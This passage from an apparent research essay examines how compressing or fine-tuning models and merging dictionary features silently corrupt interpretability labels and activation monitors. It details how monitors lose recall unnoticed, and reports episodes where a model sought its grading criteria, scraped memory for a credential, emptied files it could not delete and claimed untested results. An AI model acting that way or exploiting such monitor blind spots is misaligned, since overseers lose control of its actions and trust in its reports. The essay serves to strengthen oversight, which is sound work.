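Under magnitude pruning, output fidelity fell by 2%, while SCR fell by 36% and TPP by 71%. Part of this contrast comes from how output fidelity is scaled. It is measured against erasing a whole layer's activations, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores close to 1. The distance from a perfect score grew to about two and a half times its original size, from 0.013 to 0.032. Wanda pruning shows the contrast more clearly, because TPP fell by more than a quarter even though output fidelity was unchanged to three decimal places.

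These drops may come from the dictionary or from the pruned model itself. The pruned model may represent professions or products less distinctly, in which case no dictionary could separate them as well as before. Training an SAE from scratch on the pruned model would help to tell the two explanations apart, but Gupte and colleagues leave that for later work.

The tests are also weaker evidence about labels than they may seem. The standard SCR procedure trains new probes for each model and uses them to select the features to zero, although Gupte and colleagues describe SCR as checking whether zeroing the same features still works after pruning. If gender had moved from one set of features to another, SCR could stay high even though the old labels were wrong. Both tests measure the accuracy of probes that read the activations, so neither measures a feature's effect on the model's output.

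The results for other models were mixed. On Gemma 2 9B, magnitude pruning lowered SCR from 0.324 to 0.231 and halved TPP. On Mistral 7B, where only three layers had SAEs, SCR didn't change but TPP fell from 0.050 to 0.021, so an auditor who measured only SCR would have missed the decline.

### Where the theory and the data part

The theory correctly predicts that magnitude pruning, which had about twice the perturbation energy of the other two methods in Gemma 2 2B, does the most harm. It also predicts that SparseGPT should beat Wanda, but this mostly didn't happen. SparseGPT had the lowest energy in early, middle and late layers, yet Wanda had higher SCR and explained more variance in all three. On TPP, Wanda was ahead in the middle layers and slightly behind elsewhere. Gupte and colleagues write that SparseGPT came first on both intervention tests, which doesn't match their numbers.

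The two methods' energies were close, differing by only 2% in the middle layers, so some other property of the shift could easily determine which method does better. Also, the method with the smaller upper bound on error doesn't necessarily have the smaller error.

Depth is a bigger problem for the theory. The table shows the energy of magnitude pruning in each group of layers and how much three of the scores fell.

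| Layers | Perturbation energy | SCR | TPP | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–8) | 57.4 | −34% | −31% | −6% |
| Middle (9–17) | 47.1 | −57% | −79% | −11% |
| Late (18–25) | 53.7 | −18% | −83% | −13% |

The middle layers had the lowest energy, but their SCR fell the most. When Gupte and colleagues averaged the percentage changes over all methods and scores, the middle layers were the most sensitive at every level of pruning they tried. Taken separately, though, TPP and explained variance fell at least as much in the late layers. At layer 22, magnitude pruning raised SCR from 0.404 to 0.442 but lowered TPP from 0.062 to 0.003.

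Gupte and colleagues suggest that the middle layers accumulate shifts from all the pruned layers before them, while the energy in the table covers only the shift that each layer adds. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the late layers accumulate even more. They propose that the late layers depend less on earlier layers, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the pattern.

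If early damage does accumulate, it makes sense to prune the early layers less. The researchers tried removing 20% of the weights at the start of the model, rising to 60% from the middle onwards, while keeping the total removed about the same. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. They didn't report whether the features also fared better, which was the aim.

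### Which features reappear

One can instead train a new dictionary on the pruned model and look for the old features in it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, did this for Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They counted an old feature as surviving if it and a feature in the new dictionary were each other's nearest neighbours, with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

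More features survived Wanda than magnitude pruning. With 30% of the weights removed, 67% of features in Gemma 3 survived Wanda and 52% survived magnitude pruning. In Gemma 2, the shares were 79% and 21%. Survival fell as pruning increased. In Gemma 3, magnitude pruning left 73% of features with a match when it removed 20% of the weights and 1% when it removed 60%.

The more surprising result concerns how often features are active. Borobia and colleagues sorted the features into five equal groups by activation rate and compared survival:

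| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2, Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2, magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest group of features to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues propose that frequent features carry general information that depends on many shared weights, while rare features depend on a few specific weights that pruning is less likely to remove. They advise people who rely on a safety-relevant feature to check its activation rate, because rare features are much more likely to survive.

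This suggests that feature 412 might survive mild pruning, but the random seed may explain much of the result. When Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, only about 2–4% of the features matched, compared with 50–80% after mild pruning. They take this gap as evidence that their results reflect pruning rather than the randomness of SAE training.

That explanation does not easily account for the gap, because pruning a model should not make its dictionary more similar to the old one than leaving the model alone would. If two SAEs for the same model share 3% of their features, while SAEs for a model and its pruned copy share 70%, the second pair must have something else in common. The obvious candidate is the random seed, since Borobia and colleagues use seed 0 as the reference for comparing conditions, which suggests that both SAEs started from the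 same random directions.

A shared starting point would raise the match rate most for rare features. Training adjusts a TopK feature mainly on the inputs where it is active, so a rarely active feature may stay close to its starting direction in both runs. It would then match its counterpart regardless of how pruning changed the model. A frequent feature moves further, and two runs on different activations can move it in different directions. These SAEs also made at least 27 passes over the same 1.5 million tokens, and their agreement between seeds was far below the 30–42% that Paulo and Belrose found. Both facts would be consistent with features that stayed close to their starting directions.

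Wanda and magnitude pruning were presumably tested with the same seed, so a shared seed can't explain the difference between them, which is probably real. Training the pruned model's SAE from a different seed, or measuring how far each rare feature had moved from its starting direction, could settle how much of the rare features' survival is due to the seed. Until then, a high survival rate for rare features shouldn't reassure anyone who monitors one.

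### An experiment on effects

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that survive are the ones that matter for the model's predictions. They took the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, set each to zero, and measured how much the predictions changed. The two groups hardly differed. In unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the well-matched features and 0.696 for the badly matched, and the largest difference across six comparisons was 1.2%. Borobia and colleagues conclude that a feature's geometric survival does not predict its causal importance.

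This experiment is weak evidence for the conclusion. As described, the procedure replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature, and compares the result with the original model. The measured change then includes the effect of everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was over a third of the variance for these SAEs. The conclusion may still be right, and it would agree with the finding that matching features from different seeds often have different effects.

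Suppose the reconstruction alone changes the predictions by 0.690. If zeroing one feature adds 0.005 and zeroing another adds 0.010, the totals are 0.695 and 0.700. The second feature has twice the effect of the first, but the totals differ by only 0.7%. SCR and TPP avoid this problem by adding the reconstruction error back, so only the chosen features change. Zeroing a feature also has no effect on prompts where it is inactive, and the experiment used only 64 prompts.

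The same problem affects a comparison between models. In Gemma 3, the average change fell from 0.695 before pruning to 0.268 after. Borobia and colleagues interpret this drop as the pruned model spreading information over more features, but it could equally mean that the pruned model's predictions depend less on what the SAE leaves out.

### Whether to keep the old dictionary

Borobia and colleagues also applied the published Gemma dictionaries, without retraining, to pruned models. On Gemma 3, the dictionaries left 1.1% of the variance unexplained before pruning, 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights, and 7.7% after magnitude pruning removed half. They recommend that people who prune with Wanda keep using their existing SAEs, at least up to moderate levels of pruning.

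At the same 50% setting, Wanda raised Gemma 3's perplexity from 64 to 34,020. The SAE still reconstructed the model's activations very well, but the model could no longer predict text. The recommendation is also based on the better of two cases. On Gemma 2, Wanda at 50% raised the unexplained variance from 27% to 37%.

The number of active features is a more direct sign of trouble. On Gemma 3, magnitude pruning at 50% cut the number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5, so the typical token lost more than half of its labels. On Gemma 2, Wanda pruning at 50% raised the number from 89 to 112, so some features must have become active on tokens where they had been inactive, whether or not their labels fit those tokens.

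Gupte and colleagues, who also studied pruning, are similarly favourable to Wanda but more careful about reconstruction. They warn that a fidelity score of 0.99 can occur even when 5% of the features behave wrongly, if the others compensate. They also claim that every standard analysis with the SAE carries over to the pruned model if reconstruction, absorption, SCR and TPP all hold up. This is too strong, because the absorption test covers only first letters and the other scores average over many features. Neither they nor Borobia and colleagues compared the tokens that activate each feature before and after pruning, or tested an old label on the pruned model.

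Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) had earlier reached an even more optimistic conclusion, that retraining may be unnecessary. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, they pruned half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with Wanda and compared the old SAE with one trained from scratch on the pruned model. At the middle layer of Gemma, the old SAE had an SCR of 0.243 and the new one 0.047.

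But the new SAE had about 4,660 active features per token, against 82 for the old one, so it had hardly learned a sparse dictionary. Zeroing ten features could not have much effect when information was spread over thousands. The comparison shows that an old SAE can beat a failed replacement, but a properly trained replacement might have done better than the old one.

The 2025 study also pruned the SAE. Zeroing a quarter of its encoder and decoder weights left the explained variance at 0.867, and zeroing half lowered it to 0.828. Pruning these weights changes the intension of many features at once. As with pruning the model, the scores are averages, so they don't show which features' labels stopped fitting.

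### When training changes the model

Fine-tuning also changes a model's weights, but by training instead of deletion. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and fed the activations from before and after training into the same SAE. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the old and new activations at a late layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.960, but their SAE feature values had a cosine similarity of only 0.557. At an early layer, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

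A cosine of 0.96 between the old and new activations corresponds to an angle of 16°. The part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is then 29% as long as the parallel part. A dictionary of 262,144 features divides the space finely, so a rotation of that size can switch many features off and others on.

Chopra interprets the result as semantic change that is not visible in the raw activations. The paper does not establish this, because it does not measure how far the feature values move after a random shift of the same size. There is also little evidence about which features changed. After training on mathematics, half of the disrupted features at the early layer seemed unrelated to the task, but the sample contained only ten features.

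Experiments on images separate reconstruction from features more clearly. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, applied the original model's SAE to several fine-tuned versions of CLIP:

| Version of CLIP | Variance unexplained by the old SAE | Original features preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 100% |
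| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 19% |
| Weights averaged with the original | 0.65 | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed activations | 0.23 | 67% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old SAE reconstructed activations worse than always guessing the average would, so anyone who checked would know not to use it. The case in the last row is more dangerous because the SAE reconstructs activations almost as well as before, even though other features have replaced a third of the original ones.

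Morelli and colleagues' remedy is to use the SAE to constrain fine-tuning. Their method penalises the model for activating features that were inactive on the same image before training, which pushes it to change the strength of features that were already active instead. This is appealing for someone with a labelled dictionary because it makes the model fit the labels rather than the reverse. However, the method requires access to the training process, and it doesn't keep the features' effects on later computation constant.

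### Adapting the dictionary

If the old SAE no longer fits, one can continue training it on the new model. The features keep their numbers, but their old labels may no longer apply. A study of self-consuming training, in which each generation of a model is trained on text that the previous one generated, provides a way to test whether they do. Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B this way for five generations, and trained a control on the same amount of real text. By the last generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

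The original SAE fitted each generation of Pythia worse than the one before. In Gemma, an early layer barely changed, but a late one drifted a lot. Training the SAE further on each generation removed most of the extra reconstruction error in both models.

The researchers then used the features for 35 classification tasks, such as recognising the language or topic of a text. In Pythia, probes limited to one, two or five features still did worse than the control after the SAE had adapted, and the gap was largest with a single feature. Probes that could use every feature did about as well as the control, so the information was still in the dictionary but spread over more features. In Gemma, adapting the SAE largely repaired the few-feature probes, though some damage to SCR remained.

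A small calculation shows how reconstruction can recover without the features. Suppose two perpendicular features have values z₁ and z₂, and z₁ alone indicates whether a text is in French. Rotating both directions by 45° within their plane gives features with values

(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The two new features span the same plane, so a linear autoencoder reconstructs every input exactly as before. A probe that uses both features can still recover z₁. But if z₁ and z₂ are independent and vary equally, each new feature shares only half its variance with z₁, and the label "French" no longer fits either.

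This proof covers linear autoencoders, whose training doesn't favor one pair of directions over another. SAE training favors sparse activations, and a rotation like this usually makes more features active, so training should make such rotations less likely. This may be why Gemma's features mostly recovered. The study had only one training run for each sequence of models, so the difference between Pythia and Gemma could also be partly due to chance.

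### Concepts that return after pruning

Researchers had seen meanings move between units before they studied compressed models with SAEs. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used small models trained to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They ranked individual neurons by how strongly each responded to place names, removed the top half, and retrained the models.

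In DistilBERT, a small language model, the F1 score for recognising names fell from 0.94 to 0.03 after pruning, then recovered to 0.92 after two passes through the training data. The concept reappeared in earlier layers than before, often in neurons that had responded to related words. Those neurons now responded to place names as well, so a label written before pruning would describe only part of what they did.

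Lo and colleagues judged a neuron's meaning from its five most strongly activating tokens, which would miss weaker responses. Ranking neurons by their association with place names may also have missed the ones that mattered most. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing the top-ranked half hurt performance less than removing a random half.

The SAE studies of pruning didn't retrain the model afterwards. Pruning shifts the activations, and developers who then retrain the model to recover its performance may change the features further, because retraining can give the surviving units new functions.

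### Quantization and distillation

Gupte and colleagues leave quantization for later work in both of their pruning studies. The same formula for perturbation energy applies to quantization, because the formula doesn't depend on why the weights differ. Quantization adds a small rounding error to nearly every weight, whereas pruning makes a larger change to some of them.

If the weights follow a normal distribution and the inputs are independent and equally large, removing the smaller half of the weights takes away about 7% of their total squared size. Rounding every weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values, which needs four bits, causes an error of about 1.4%. By this rough estimate, four-bit rounding has about a fifth of the energy of magnitude pruning at 50%. Real inputs are neither independent nor equally large, and some schemes also round the activations, which adds a further shift. A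 low energy would also be a poor guide to the effect on a rare feature whose match lies close to its threshold.

Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the outputs of the old one, so the argument about small shifts doesn't apply. If the new model's activations have fewer entries, the old encoder can't take them as input. Even if the sizes match, the new model may not represent anything along the same directions, because it is trained only to imitate the outputs. To reuse the labels, someone would have to train a new dictionary and match its features to the old ones by the text that activates them.

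## What a silent change does to oversight

The argument that silent changes of meaning endanger oversight has three premises:

1. Some oversight relies on a feature or direction responding to what its label describes.
2. Merging features or compressing the model can change what the feature or direction responds to.
3. The checks people routinely run afterwards don't reveal the change.

If all three are true, an overseer can act on a false description without warning. How much this matters depends on which safeguards use labelled features and how often real updates change those features.

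### Where developers use features

Anthropic publishes a safety report called a *system card* with each major Claude release. In February 2026, it described using SAE features experimentally, alongside other interpretability methods, to investigate Claude Opus 4.6. In its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported using features to screen transcripts from the model's training. It chose features for concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is graded).

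The screening flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value reached the top 1% of values in a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model writing fiction. People read the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria it would be scored on. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems found this way, but it never trained the model on the features' activations.

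In this procedure, the labels determine which transcripts people see, but people judge the transcripts themselves. A wrong label can waste their time or keep them from seeing a transcript, but it isn't enough on its own to find the model at fault.

Dictionary features may already be losing this role. The review of internal activations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, does not mention them. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which writes a description of each activation. In one session, the model reported test results for a game strategy, although it had no means of running code. The autoencoder's descriptions of the activations at those words included a statement that the model had never run the test. This method stores no labels that could go out of date, but the autoencoder might become less accurate if the model changed.

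The safeguards that act on users' requests mostly use other tools. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe linear and more complex probes that Google DeepMind trained only to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes now running in Google's public Gemini models. They also note that separate classifiers for requests and responses have become standard for the most capable models, citing Anthropic's and Google's 2025 system cards.

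A bad merge in a feature dictionary mostly has little to damage, because few safeguards depend on dictionaries. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* likewise concludes that attempts to use feature dictionaries for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. For merged features, the argument about oversight currently applies more to investigations of a model than to the systems that block requests.

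A linear probe, like a dictionary feature, is a direction with a label. Merging dictionary features can't affect a probe, because it doesn't use a dictionary, but changing the model can. A probe's advantage over most dictionary features is that it was trained on examples with known answers, so it can be tested again on the same examples.

### Frozen monitors on updated models

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests what happens when developers update a model but keep its old probes. The benchmark uses two models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and four monitors. Three monitors detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and the fourth distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe. Duan trained each probe on the original model, then applied it unchanged to versions produced by twelve kinds of update.

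Each cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe-training sample. Duan completed only 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells because some quantized versions of Gemma weren't available. The main score is AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Duan called an AUC loss of at least 0.05 a big drop and counted a probe as unusable if its AUC fell below 0.70.

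| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, added into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

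LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights. Developers can keep this addition separate or add it into the weights permanently, and the choice made almost no difference to the probes. People also call the permanent version "merging", but it is unrelated to merging features.

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports it for probes trained on one of the same datasets. Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve what a model computes, while fine-tuning can rotate its internal representations.

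These results are mixed evidence that compression changes what a direction responds to. They are reassuring about quantization, at least for probes that separate broad categories. They don't cover weight pruning, which lowered SCR and TPP in Gemma 2 2B, or rare dictionary features, which a small shift can push across a threshold. Duan cites an earlier study of SAEs in which compression damaged features while perplexity stayed stable. The strongest evidence in the benchmark concerns fine-tuning, which isn't compression, though developers often fine-tune a model after compressing it.

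The size of the problem also depends on the monitor:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Unsafe or only apparently unsafe | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

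These rates include quantization, which made up a third of the cells but caused only 16 of the 768 big drops. So at least 82% of the probes for personal information must have had a big drop after fine-tuning. This may be partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions retrained the model to remove personal information from text. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always make the probe for it unreliable, since training on refusals left the monitor for unsafe requests fairly stable.

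### Why routine checks can miss the change

A small drop in AUC is weak evidence that a monitor still works well, because AUC averages over all possible thresholds and a deployed monitor uses only one, usually a strict one. The monitor for high-stakes situations lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but its recall at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms fell by almost 12 percentage points. The recall figures are rough, because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false alarms.

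Most routine checks don't test the monitor. Developers who update a model usually look at its loss or its performance on tasks, and a model can do well on both after its internal directions have rotated. Duan concludes that the monitor's failure is invisible unless someone measures the monitor again. Reconstruction is a similarly weak check on dictionary features, because merging two rare features barely changes it.

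So the third premise holds for the checks people usually run, but a suitable check would often find the problem. Duan tried to predict which monitors would fail before testing them on the updated model, using the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original activations. For unseen types of update, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect ordering), compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. For an unseen model, the predictor was hardly better than the table, at 0.67 against 0.64, though with only two models it had little to learn from. Such a ranking can help an overseer decide which monitors to test first, but it can't guarantee that the others still work.

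The old probes were surprisingly easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In a separate set of 216 cells, this method repaired all 111 that needed it. The criterion was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost AUC, but typical recovery was much higher. The probes for personal information started at an AUC of 0.855 and returned to 0.853–0.861. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations failed badly, so the repair depended on pairing the two models' activations for the same prompt.

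Training new probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The information was still in the activations, but along different directions from the ones the old probes used.

Merging features is different from drift in a monitor. If an engineer merges features 412 and 977, the model's activations stay the same, so a map from the new activations to the old ones would change nothing. The dictionary no longer shows a distinction that is still present in those activations.

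### Ten times as many alerts

Suppose a monitor raises an alert whenever feature 412 is active, and merging that feature with feature 977 increases the number of alerts from 200 to 2,000. If each alert takes three minutes to read, reading them all takes 100 hours instead of 10.

Nobody would overlook this, so the merge seems far from silent. But a sudden flood of alerts looks like a threshold that is too low, and the obvious response is to raise it until the monitor again produces 200. If lies by the assistant and lies by story characters activate the merged feature equally strongly, the higher threshold keeps a tenth of each:

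| | Before the merge | After the merge | After raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| True cases among them | 180 | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 20 | 1,820 | 182 |
| True cases missed | 60 | 60 | 222 |
| Precision | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | 7.5% |

The merge lowered precision, and the correction lowered recall without improving precision. The number of alerts is back to normal, so an overseer who tracks only that number will think the problem is solved.

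This result depends on the assumption of equal scores. If a true case is twice as likely as a false alarm to pass the new threshold, about 33 true cases remain. If it is half as likely, perhaps because fiction describes lies more vividly, only about 9 remain. If every true case scored above every false alarm, the monitor could keep all 180, but then the merged feature's strength would still distinguish the two.

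A threshold set as a percentile can cause this loss without anyone choosing it. If a screening procedure flags the top 1% of transcripts and someone recalculates the cutoff after a merge, the procedure still flags about the same number of transcripts, but the content of the flagged set changes.

A second stage that reads the text can undo much of the damage, but only if the cases reach it. Suppose a classifier correctly sorts 95% of true cases and 95% of false alarms. If it receives all 2,000 alerts, it passes on 171 true cases and 91 false alarms, a precision of 65%. If a higher threshold leaves only 200 alerts, it passes on about 17 true cases.

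Kramár and colleagues use two stages like this to save money. Their probe clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only those in between to a language model. In their tests, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, although the error bars were wide, and used the language model for less than a tenth of requests. The saving depends on trusting the probe at both extremes. If an update lowered a real attack's score below the lower cutoff, the probe would clear it and the language model would never check it.

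### Monitors, interventions and audit reports

When a monitor has the wrong label, people can discover the problem by reading its alerts. A reviewer who finds that 182 of 200 alerts were for lies by fictional characters will probably suspect the feature. Missed cases produce no alerts to review, so people are more likely to correct the monitor's false alarms than its misses.

An intervention acts on the model, so a wrong label can change what users receive. Suppressing the merged feature to stop the assistant from lying might fail to prevent the lies, and might also make the assistant worse at writing dishonest characters. Suppose the merged feature's decoder direction minimises reconstruction error, and feature 977 supplies nine tenths of that direction because it is more common. If the two original directions are perpendicular and the merged feature has the same strength as before, setting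 it to zero removes only a tenth of what feature 412 contributed along its own direction.

Even without a merge, labels don't reliably predict what amplifying or suppressing a feature will do. In one episode from the April system card, Claude Mythos Preview lacked a credential it needed and searched the memory of a running program for one. When Anthropic amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model did this less often, because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also made the search less common, but because the model pursued the task in ordinary ways instead. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common and stronger amplification made it rarer.

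A feature's strength therefore matters as well as its direction. The plain average of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has a length of 0.71. An engineer who replaced one of them with that average and kept the old steering setting would push the model 29% less hard, which could turn a setting that causes refusals into one that encourages the behaviour. Changes to the model can have similar consequences. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. At least an intervention's results appear in the model's output, so someone who reruns the original tests has a fair chance of noticing the change.

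Readers of an audit report have less evidence, because they see the label and the conclusion but usually not the activations. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated that Claude Mythos 5 was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. A claim like this goes beyond a description of the actions, and it is only as reliable as the tools' interpretation of the activations.

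In a more specific example from the April card, the model lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic worried that training on this kind of episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding. If that feature had also responded to ordinary apologies, the same activation would have been much weaker evidence of guilt.

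With the merged lying feature, an auditor might report that the assistant's lies had increased tenfold when the model hadn't changed. After someone raised the threshold, the next auditor might report that the problem had gone away. Either statement could influence whether the model is released, and it would stay in the report even after engineers fixed the monitor.

A report can also describe a version of the model that has since changed. Anthropic ran the April analyses on several early versions of Mythos Preview and warned that their behaviour might not fully represent the final model's. In the September review, all the activations came from an early snapshot. Using several methods gives some protection. For the April card, Anthropic also built a probe to detect whether the model thought it was being tested. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with written descriptions of the same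 activations, so Anthropic chose its examples from transcripts that both methods had flagged. A mistaken label would mislead a reader about those examples only if the other method was wrong too.

### Whether relabelling is enough

One reply is that the problem is poor record-keeping, and that engineers should write a new label after every merge. That may well be enough when the merged features are near-duplicates, or when someone only wants to know whether a text involves falsehood, because a broader label such as "someone says something false" would fit.

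A true label would also stop an auditor from reporting every activation as a lie by the assistant. But it wouldn't help the auditor find the 180 tokens where the assistant was lying, because the merged feature still activates on 1,820 others. To find the lies, the auditor would have to find another feature that separates the two cases, read all the alerts, or build a new detector.

Building a monitor for feature 412 should still be possible, because the merge did not change the model's activations. In a ReLU dictionary, the simplest solution is to save the feature's encoder weights and threshold before merging. These are a few thousand numbers for a typical small model, and they work as a monitor without the rest of the dictionary. An engineer can then merge the features for readers who want a shorter list, while the monitor keeps using the original feature. If nobody saved the weights and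 threshold, the auditor needs labelled examples of both kinds of lie to train a probe, and rare cases like these are the hardest to collect.

Relabelling is even less helpful when the model has changed. An accurate new label for one of Duan's stale probes might be "personal information, but less reliably than before". An overseer who read it would know not to trust the probe, but someone who needs to find personal information would do better to realign or retrain the probe.

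## How to detect a change of meaning

Comparing a feature before and after an edit is a more direct way to detect a change of meaning than checking reconstruction scores or alert counts, which can look normal even when a label has become false. The comparison needs separate tests for the feature's extension, intension, effect and label. It also needs a fifth test for relations between features, because a merge can make people's inferences about unedited features false.

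### Extension

The extension test runs the old and new versions of a feature on the same reference inputs and lists which inputs activate only the old version, only the new one, or both. This needs no human judgment, so an engineer can run it on every feature. It detects when a feature starts activating on different inputs, even if its activation rate stays the same. It misses changes on inputs unlike any in the reference set, and it misses changes in activation strength unless one measures those separately. *From Weights to Features* (2026) measures them by averaging how far a feature's value moves from its value in the original model.

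The lists don't show whether the label still fits, so judges have to read a sample of the inputs, including some that leave the feature inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A judge who sees only the dogs and the cat, which activate the unit, would rate "animal" as highly as "pet", because both labels fit all three pictures. The bear, monkey and flamingo show that "animal" is too broad, because they are animals but don't activate the unit.

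Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 methods of scoring labels by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the scores fell. Only five methods passed, including F1 and Jaccard overlap. Methods that use only the strongest activations failed, as did AUC, the usual score for monitors.

### How many inputs to judge

Suppose a label's precision was p₁ before an edit and is p₂ after it, with p̄ as the average of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level, the number of activating inputs to judge for each version is

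n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall in precision | Judged inputs per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 686 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 |

With 50 inputs per version, the chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% is only about 29%. Rare features may not supply enough inputs. For a feature active on 20 tokens per million, collecting 199 inputs takes about 10 million tokens of text.

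The formula assumes two separate samples. If both versions of the feature run on the same text, judges need to assess each input that activates both versions only once, and can concentrate on the inputs that activate just one.

An edit can add a small subconcept that a small sample is likely to miss. If the subconcept makes up 1% of the inputs that activate the feature, a random sample of n inputs contains no example of it with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability falls below 5% at n = 299, while a sample of 50 would include an example only 39% of the time. The sample has to be random across all activation strengths, because if the subconcept activates the feature weakly, the strongest examples might never include it, no matter how many of them people read.

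Missed cases are much harder to find. Feature 412, "the assistant says what it represents as false", was inactive on 999,800 tokens of the invented reference text, and 60 of those tokens fit its label. A random sample would need about 50,000 inactive tokens to have a 95% chance of including one of these 60. Searching where misses are likely is more efficient, for example among inputs that activated only the old version of the feature or that activate a feature with a similar direction. Estimating recall from these samples requires weighting each group of inputs by its size.

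Judging every feature this way is impractical. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, 199 inputs per version would mean about 6.5 million judgments. A 5% significance level would also flag about 800 features even if nothing had changed. It makes more sense to screen all features by overlap and judge only those that a monitor, report or intervention relies on.

### Intension

To test the intension, an engineer compares the encoder weights, thresholds and decoder directions of the two versions. This can reveal a change that doesn't show up on the reference text. The comparison misses any change caused by compressing the model while keeping the dictionary fixed, because all these numbers stay the same.

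The comparison has to include the encoder, because features with identical decoder directions can have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this on SAEs for vision models, using two altered copies of each dictionary. The first copy kept the decoder directions but had the encoder weights and biases moved to other features. Every feature still had a decoder cosine of 1 with its original, but none of the 640 features tested kept its effect. In the second copy, each decoder direction was divided by a positive number, and the feature's encoder weights and bias were multiplied by the same number. This doesn't change what a ReLU feature adds to the activation, and all 640 features kept their effects.

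The raw numbers can differ even when nothing important has changed. Scaling every decoder direction to length 1 and adjusting the encoder to match prevents this false alarm.

### Relations

The relations test counts the implications between features that an edit adds or removes. These implications have exceptions in real models, so Grandien and colleagues measure the share of inputs activating feature A that also activate feature B. One can choose a cutoff, such as 99%, and list the pairs whose share crosses it after an edit. This detects the kind of side effect that conservativity rules out in ontologies.

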